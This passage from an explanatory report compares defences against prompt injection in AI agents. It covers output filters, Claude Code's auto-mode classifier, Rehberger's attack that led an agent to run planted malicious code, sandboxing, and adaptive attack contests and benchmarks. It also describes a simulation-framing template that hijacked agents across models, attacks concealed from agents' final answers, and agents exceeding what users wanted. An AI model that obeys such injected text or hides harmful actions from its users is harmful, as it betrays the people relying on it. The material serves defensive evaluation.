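They also did not try an attack that used only tool calls the agent was allowed to make. This matters for coding agents, which often need permission to run tests or install packages, either of which can be enough to run an attacker's code.

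### Checking what comes out

Software can also check an agent's output before anyone receives it. In April 2026, Deep, Emmons and colleagues tested this in *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*. They put three secrets, including a login token, in the system prompt of Gemini 2.5 Pro and had a second AI system try to extract them. The attacking system sent ten messages per round and used the responses to improve its next messages. It posed as the user, so the test was closer to a jailbreak than to a prompt injection.

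Telling the model never to reveal the secrets worked for 49 rounds before a serious leak. Repeating the security rules at both ends of the prompt lasted longest among the defences that relied on the model, at 277 rounds. A simple filter that blocked any response containing part of the system prompt leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks. (The paper also describes six runs of 5,000 attacks each, which would make 30,000.)

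The perfect score was almost guaranteed, because the filter and the researchers' scoring detected leaks in nearly the same way, by looking for exact matches. Both would have missed a secret that the model spelled out letter by letter or put in a simple code. Deep and colleagues acknowledge this gap. Most of them work for Swept AI, which sells AI testing.

Exact matching is still an easy way to stop an agent from accidentally posting a known password in a public comment. It can't detect a bad code approval or a misleading incident summary, because these contain no fixed string to search for. Deep and colleagues also recommend keeping secrets out of prompts, which protects the secrets even from an attacker who can encode them.

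### Claude Code's auto mode

Claude Code used to ask its user before running most commands. In auto mode, a classifier makes these decisions instead. Anthropic lets the agent read files and edit the current project without this check. The classifier, itself a language model, judges riskier actions, such as running commands or fetching web pages. It sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its tool calls. An injection in a web page therefore can't address the classifier directly, though it can still influence the agent. (A separate probe screens tool results for injections.)

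The classifier first makes a quick decision that errs towards blocking. If that decision is to block, it reasons through the case before making a final decision. On 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic's staff, the second step cut the false positive rate from 8.5% to 0.4%. But the full system missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted, and 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to steal data. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer method. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, it asks the user.

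These error rates would be unacceptable if users otherwise reviewed requests carefully, but Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) argues that they usually don't, since they approve 97% of them. In a study with 1,053 paid testers, a clearly dangerous command replaced one of the commands each tester had to approve or reject. Only 13.6% of the testers rejected it, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers rejected about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session, but only 5% after 50 or more requests. They may have been less cautious than usual because they were not working on their own projects, but the gap between the testers and auto mode is very large.

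Anthropic also commissioned a prompt injection test from Trajectory Labs, which tried 72 scenarios ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode. The same attacks succeeded 5.83% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol in a similar mode of OpenAI's Codex, and 19.03% when Codex had full access. OpenAI's own benchmarks had suggested a failure rate below 3% for that model, so the results depend heavily on which attacks are used.

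The test shows more about the Claude models than about auto mode. Even with no permission checks, the attacks had an average success rate of only 0.09%, or less than one success per 720 attempts. Trajectory Labs also developed the attacks against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, and did not adapt them to the newer ones.

The 720 attempts were not independent, because they consisted of ten attempts at each of 72 scenarios. If they had been independent, zero successes would mean, with 95% confidence, that the true success rate for such attacks was below about 0.4%. If all ten attempts at a scenario always had the same result, the test would amount to 72 attempts, and the limit would be about 4%.

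### Rehberger's attack

Auto mode became the default for many users on 14 August. On 26 August, the security researcher Johann Rehberger published an attack on Claude Opus 5 running in auto mode. According to The Next Web's *A researcher hijacked Claude Code*, the attack began with a request to summarise a web page. The page led the agent to download some files, including a program that it refused to run. The agent wrote its own program instead, which unintentionally loaded malicious code from one of the other downloaded files. The attacker could then run commands on the computer.

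Rehberger tested three versions of the attack five times each. Crosley reports three, three and four successes in *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary*. With so few runs, three successes out of five are compatible with a true success rate from about 15% to 95%. Rehberger doesn't present the results as a general success rate.

This result and Anthropic's can both be right, because Trajectory Labs tested whether planted instructions could take over the agent, while Rehberger's attack did not depend on the agent obeying any. Willison (2026), in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*, agrees with a reader who argued that the attack was therefore not a classic prompt injection. The agent was trying to do what the user had asked, in a folder that an attacker had prepared. Friendly Fire similarly relied on a step that looked like a normal part of the task.

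Each step in Rehberger's attack was also reasonable by itself, so the attack is hard to stop with a classifier that judges actions. The classifier doesn't see tool results, so it probably had little information about what the downloaded files contained. In a few runs, Claude noticed the malicious program and tried to stop it, but auto mode blocked Claude's command.

Rehberger also designed his attack for the system he was testing, while Trajectory Labs used attacks developed for an older model. When Anthropic published its result, Willison (2026) responded with a commentary also titled *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. He asked for more independent confirmation and doubted that any version of auto mode could stop a malicious package if a project's test instructions included running it.

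Anthropic told Rehberger that auto mode was working as designed. In Rehberger's paraphrase, the company called it a convenience feature that relies on a best-effort classifier and does not guarantee security. The Next Web found no public response from Anthropic. The company's August announcement had already acknowledged that auto mode does not eliminate risk. When auto mode was first released, The Decoder reported that Anthropic still recommended using a sandbox.

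### Sandboxes, network limits and narrow credentials

A sandbox is an isolated environment, such as a virtual machine, that limits which files and programs an agent can reach. Rehberger recommends running unattended coding agents in one, restricting their network access, monitoring them, and keeping personal files and login keys out of their reach. With these measures, the agent could still have loaded the malicious code, but there would have been little for the code to steal, and it might not have been able to contact the attacker.

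The main drawback of sandboxing is inconvenience. Anthropic notes that users have to configure a sandbox for each new capability, and that an agent can't stay fully isolated if it needs access to the network or the rest of the computer. A coding agent often needs both, to download packages or test a program against a real database.

Network limits control which services an agent can contact, but not what it sends to them. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) gives the example of an attacker who can use an agent's permitted email access to send out private data in a message that looks normal. An approved code-hosting site where anyone can open an account carries the same risk. A shorter list of approved services is safer but blocks more legitimate work.

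Narrow credentials limit what an agent can do on other systems. An agent that sorts bug reports, for example, might get a key that can add labels but can't publish software. But this means somebody has to create, track and replace many separate keys. Narrow credentials also aren't enough if the agent can alter files that a more privileged program will use, as Cline's bug-sorting agent could through a shared cache.

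Human approval works best when people don't have to give it often. Claude Code's users reject only 3% of requests to take a single action but 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval. Users will reject some plans over programming choices rather than security, but the rejections suggest that people do read the plans. A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks turned off, which avoids the smaller requests altogether.

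None of these measures solves the code reviewer's main problem. A sandbox would protect the computer the reviewer runs on, and narrow credentials would stop it from editing the code directly. But the reviewer has to be able to approve changes, and an attacker who can influence its verdict doesn't need any other permission. The company could let it approve only changes to low-risk files, such as documentation, and require a person to approve the rest, but the company would then lose much of the time it hoped to save. It would also have to keep AGENTS.md off the low-risk list, even though that file looks like documentation.

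## Testing defences against attackers who adapt

Companies choosing between these defences have to rely on published tests, and the results depend heavily on how hard the testers tried.

### Four kinds of attack

When Nasr and colleagues attacked 12 published defences in October 2025, all their attacks followed the same loop. The attacker proposes some text, scores its effect on the defended system, keeps the most promising attempts and uses them to write new ones. The researchers ran this loop in four ways:

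- Gradient methods use a model's internal calculations to work out which tokens to change. They need access to those calculations and are still unreliable on language models.
- Reinforcement learning trains an attacker model on the results of its own attempts. For each example it ran 32 sessions of five attempts, and it could read the part of the research paper that explained the defence.
- Search keeps a pool of injections and has a language model rewrite the better ones, for up to 800 attempts. A second model scores each attempt from 1 to 10, so the search can build on near misses.
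- Human attackers competed online for $20,000 in prizes. More than 500 people took part. They could watch the agent's reasoning and tool calls, but nobody told them which defence they faced, or whether there was one.

For each defence, Nasr and colleagues chose the methods they thought most likely to work. They used gradients on only one.

People and the search program attacked the same 29 scenarios. In each one, at least one person succeeded, while the search succeeded in 69% of them. The comparison favours the people, because hundreds of them could try each scenario and the search had a single run. Three participants attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75%, and the other two did worse than the search. One run of the search therefore did about as well as one skilled person, but it missed attacks that a large group could find.

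The contest also showed that a success rate per attempt can be misleading. With Spotlighting and two of the detectors, attempts on most models succeeded more often than they did with no defence. A detector shouldn't make an agent easier to hijack, so the people who attacked the defended version were probably more skilled or had already learned what worked.

Automated attackers can also score highly without carrying out a meaningful attack. Against StruQ, the attacker model repeated a phrase many times, which made the target more likely to echo it. This is weak evidence about how well the defence works, so Nasr and colleagues checked the successful attacks by hand.

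The researchers left out defences such as CaMeL, which plan an agent's actions before it reads untrusted text, because the attacks could not have succeeded in most of the test scenarios. They suggest testing these defences on tasks where the plan must depend on what the agent reads.

### AutoDojo

Contests are expensive and hard to repeat. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents an automated test that adapts its injections to whatever defence an agent has. The attacker receives only the result of each injection, with no information about which defence is running or what the user will ask.

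A language model looks at a ranked list of earlier injections, guesses what kind of defence is stopping the weaker ones, and writes a new injection. The software then tries it on several user requests that lead the agent to the same text. The score of an injection x is

S(x) = the number of requests for which the agent carries out the attacker's task

This measure is realistic for an attacker who leaves one message where many agents will read it. An attacker who redirects payments, for example, can count the payments that arrive without knowing how many attempts failed. A count over several requests also distinguishes an injection that works reliably from one that succeeded once by chance.

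Ma and colleagues tested ten defences on five models. With GPT-4o mini running the agent, five defences kept the success rate of fixed attacks close to zero, but only Progent, which checks tool calls against a list of permissions, did the same against AutoDojo's adaptive attacks. The detector PIGuard blocked every fixed attack, but 28.0% of AutoDojo's attacks succeeded. Nasr and colleagues achieved a higher success rate against PIGuard on other models, but their search had access to its confidence score and could write a separate injection for each request.

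Attacks also succeeded much more often when the user's request named no action, as when a developer asks an agent to do whatever a bug report says. Ma and colleagues compared such requests with two other groups. Requests in one group name an action and all its details, such as renaming one function in one file. Requests in the other name the action but leave the details to something the agent will read, such as installing the package version listed in a README.

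When a request is open-ended, almost any action could be what the user wanted, so the agent and its defences have little to compare an injected instruction with. Ma and colleagues point out that people usually leave at least some details to the agent. A developer who tells an agent to "deal with the open issues" gives an attacker more opportunity than one who names the file and the change.

### The Gray Swan contests

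*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a contest that tested 13 models without adding any particular defence. Gray Swan, a company that tests the security of AI systems, ran the contest with several AI developers and the UK and US governments' AI testing institutes. The 464 participants made 271,588 attack attempts.

Each of the 41 scenarios puts an agent in the middle of a task, such as reviewing a pull request or sorting email. The participant writes one piece of text that the agent will read. To succeed, the text usually has to make the agent take a particular harmful action without any sign of this appearing in the agent's final answer. Software checks the action, and an LLM judge checks the answer.

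Participants could see the whole conversation and knew exactly which action they had to make the agent take, which is more than most real attackers would know. But they could not send a second message after seeing how the agent reacted to the first.

Attacks succeeded in 3.2% of attempts overall, with rates from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Of the 37 scenarios that counted towards the results, participants succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37 and against Opus 4.5 in 13. Participants kept succeeding at a fairly steady rate throughout, with no sign that they were running out of weaknesses to exploit, even in the more resistant models.

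These rates are lower than the rates of harmful actions because they also require the attack to stay hidden. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and its final answer also met the judge's criteria in about 53% of those cases. For Opus 4.5, the final answer met the criteria in 24% of the cases where it took the harmful action. If the final answer reveals what happened, a developer who reads it can respond sooner, but the agent may already have approved the change or sent out the data.

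Dziemian and colleagues then reran 2,679 successful attacks on every model. Attacks that had succeeded against Opus 4.5 worked on other models 44–81% of the time, but those that had succeeded against Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, never worked on Opus 4.5. One template, which told the agent it was in a simulation with special controls, needed only small changes to work in 21 scenarios and on nine models.

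This pattern creates a problem for anyone who reuses the attacks as a test. Only 44 of the 2,679 attacks came from people who had beaten Opus 4.5, and most were made against less resistant models. A strong model can therefore score well mainly because few of the attacks were good enough to threaten it.

Gray Swan repeats the contest to keep the attacks current. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists six rounds between late 2025 and August 2026. It also describes a three-week contest with large prizes for attacks on agents in the software that customers use.

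### Two tests of Claude Fable 5.1

Gray Swan also turns attacks from its contests into a fixed benchmark. The version in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, published on 1 September, has 1,804 attacks in 37 scenarios. Gray Swan chose attacks that had worked on several models, and Anthropic reports scores only for models that were not targets in the contests. The table shows the chance that an attacker succeeds at least once:

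| Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% |

The best model from another developer, Gemini 3.7 Flash, scored 9.2% at 15 attempts, and most others scored between 24% and 53%. In Fable 5.1's coding scenarios, the figure at 15 attempts was 0.3%.

Nobody revised these attacks to beat Fable 5.1, so the benchmark mainly shows how well the model resists attacks that people developed against others.

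For an adaptive test, Anthropic used Shade, Gray Swan's automated attacker. Gray Swan trained it on 40 coding scenarios using earlier Claude models, then ran it on newer models in the same 40 scenarios, with 200 attempts at each. It later trained a stronger version for longer and on more varied attacks. The table gives the share of attempts that succeeded, followed by the number of scenarios with at least one success. The probes are Anthropic's injection detectors for tool results. All the models could reason before acting:

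| Model | First attacker | First attacker, with probes | Stronger attacker | Stronger attacker, with probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.26% (31) | 2.05% (18) | 56.87% (38) | 12.80% (36) |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9.70% (31) | 2.42% (20) | 86.87% (40) | 34.09% (39) |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.68% (27) | 0.39% (11) | 90.93% (40) | 18.21% (40) |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.30% (7) | 0.09% (5) | 19.47% (36) | 15.76% (35) |

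A test with only the first attacker would have made Opus 5 look safer than Fable 5.1. The stronger attacker reversed that order.

The probes stopped more than three quarters of the attempts on Fable 5.1 that would otherwise have succeeded in both tests. But with 200 attempts, the stronger attacker still succeeded at least once in 36 scenarios, compared with 38 without the probes. On Sonnet 5, the probes made little difference to the stronger attacker. Anthropic doesn't say that the attacker practised against the probes, and an attacker that did might get past them more often.

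Anthropic considers the test deliberately generous to the attacker. A real attacker usually doesn't know the exact task and risks detection with each failure. The argument that attackers don't know the task is weaker for products that anyone can buy.

These results are for a model that Anthropic has since replaced. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) announced the newer version on 9 November. The newer version's system card also has a section on prompt injection. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reviews the card, including that section.

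### What repeated attempts add up to

If every attempt has the same chance p of success, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Fable 5.1's scores on the fixed benchmark fit this formula. Five of 7,124 attempts succeeded, or 0.07%, and at that rate the formula gives 1.0% for 15 attempts. With so few successes, though, the score would have been about the same if all five had come from one scenario.

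The coding results don't fit. The first attacker succeeded in 9.26% of attempts on Fable 5.1. If that were the chance in every scenario, the probability that a scenario would survive 200 attempts would be

(1 − 0.0926)²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.000000004

or about four in a billion. All 40 scenarios should have fallen, but nine survived. With the probes on, a rate of 2.05% should have broken about 39 scenarios, and the attacker broke 18. The stronger attacker succeeded in more than half of all attempts and still failed 200 times in a row in two scenarios.

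The successes must therefore cluster in certain scenarios. Suppose an attacker makes ten attempts at each of two scenarios, and the average success rate per attempt is 10%. If the rate is 10% in both, the attacker has a 65% chance of breaking each one. If it is 20% in one and zero in the other, the chances are 89% and zero, an average of 45%. Whenever the rates differ between scenarios, putting the average rate into the formula overestimates how many scenarios the attacker will break.

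In the nine scenarios where the first attacker never succeeded, the success rate was probably below 1.5% each, since a higher rate would usually have produced at least one success in 200 independent attempts. The other 31 had an average rate of 11.9%. A company whose agent does work like that in the more vulnerable of these scenarios faces a higher risk than the overall rate, and an attacker who can choose between targets will look for such companies.

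Repeated attempts may also be less varied than they look. If an attack program relies on one trick, it can fail 200 times where that trick doesn't work, and a different program might still succeed.

### Why Fable 5's score changed between June and September

Anthropic's June 2026 *System Card* for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 reported that Shade succeeded in 0.45% of coding attempts without safeguards and 0.41% with them. The company's September card reported a 9.70% success rate against Fable 5. Both cards describe 40 scenarios, 200 attempts at each and an attacker trained on earlier models.

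The main difference is which model answered. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same model, but Fable 5 has extra safeguards against its use for cyberattacks or biological weapons. When these safeguards detect a risky request, they can pass it to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. In June, Anthropic tested Mythos 5 without this fallback to measure the model itself. By September, it required outside testers to leave the safeguards on. In the coding test, Opus 4.8 answered 99% of the requests to Fable 5 that received a valid response.

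The 9.70% therefore almost entirely reflects how Opus 4.8 performed. In June, the same attacker set-up succeeded in 7.03% of attempts on Opus 4.8 when the model could reason first. Anthropic doesn't explain why the rate was higher in September.

Anthropic also corrected a mistake in earlier results, where some tests labelled "without thinking" had let the models reason before acting. The mistake didn't affect the Fable 5 and Mythos 5 results, which came from tests with reasoning, so it doesn't explain the change.

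In the June card, Anthropic called Fable 5 its most resistant generally available model because it shared Mythos 5's resistance. The September results show that this doesn't hold when the weaker fallback model takes over. On coding tasks like these, a safeguard against another kind of misuse made the product more vulnerable to prompt injection. An injected instruction to steal login keys probably looks like a request for help with hacking, so the injection itself may trigger the switch to the fallback. Anthropic says it is working on how its classifiers interact.

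Fable 5.1 has the same problem. Opus 4.8 answered 95% of the requests sent to Fable 5.1 in the first coding test and about 64% in the test with the stronger attacker. Every successful attack came through Opus 4.8, and none succeeded in the 369 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself in the first test or the 2,826 it answered in the second. That is encouraging, but the classifier decided which requests Fable 5.1 answered, and those may have contained weaker attacks. Security teams should be especially careful with these results, since their work may trigger the fallback often.

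The fallback also allows an unplanned comparison of the three kinds of test on Opus 4.8. Attacks from the fixed benchmark succeeded once in 1,653 attempts, or 0.06%. The first version of Shade succeeded in 9.77% of the Fable 5.1 requests that Opus 4.8 answered. The stronger version succeeded in 56.87% of all requests. Opus 4.8 answered 64% of them, which implies a success rate of about 89% against it. The scenarios also differed, so the attacks may not explain the whole gap. But a company that looked only at the fixed benchmark would have had no warning of the other two results.

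### What a credible test report states

Nasr and colleagues point out that a test can never prove a defence robust. At best, people try as hard as they can to break it and fail. Readers can judge how hard they tried only if the report includes:

- What the attacker knew. The report should say whether the attacker could read a description of the defence, see its scores and practise on the test scenarios. It should also say who had the last turn. In June, Anthropic's safeguards let through 6.5% of browser attacks on Mythos 5. An updated version let through none in the same 129 scenarios, but the card doesn't say that the attackers could revise their attacks afterwards. The order also matters for GPT-Red, whose attacks OpenAI used to train the model it then tested, and for auto mode, which did much better against attacks built for an older model than against Rehberger's.
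- How many attempts the attacker made. On an older Gray Swan benchmark in the June card, Mythos 5, Mythos Preview and Opus 4.8 all had a success rate of 0.1% after one attempt. After 100, the rates were 4.8%, 6.1% and 9.6%. A report should also give results for each scenario.
- How many harmless items the defence flagged. A detector that flags everything would stop every attack.
- How many ordinary tasks the agent still completed. PIGuard's relatively good resistance to adaptive attacks, for example, came at a high cost in completed tasks.
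- Which model and settings produced the results, including any fallback.

Anthropic's September coding results do well on the first two points and the last, except that they aren't broken down by scenario. They also don't include false positives or completed tasks, so a company can't tell how often the probes would interrupt its developers.
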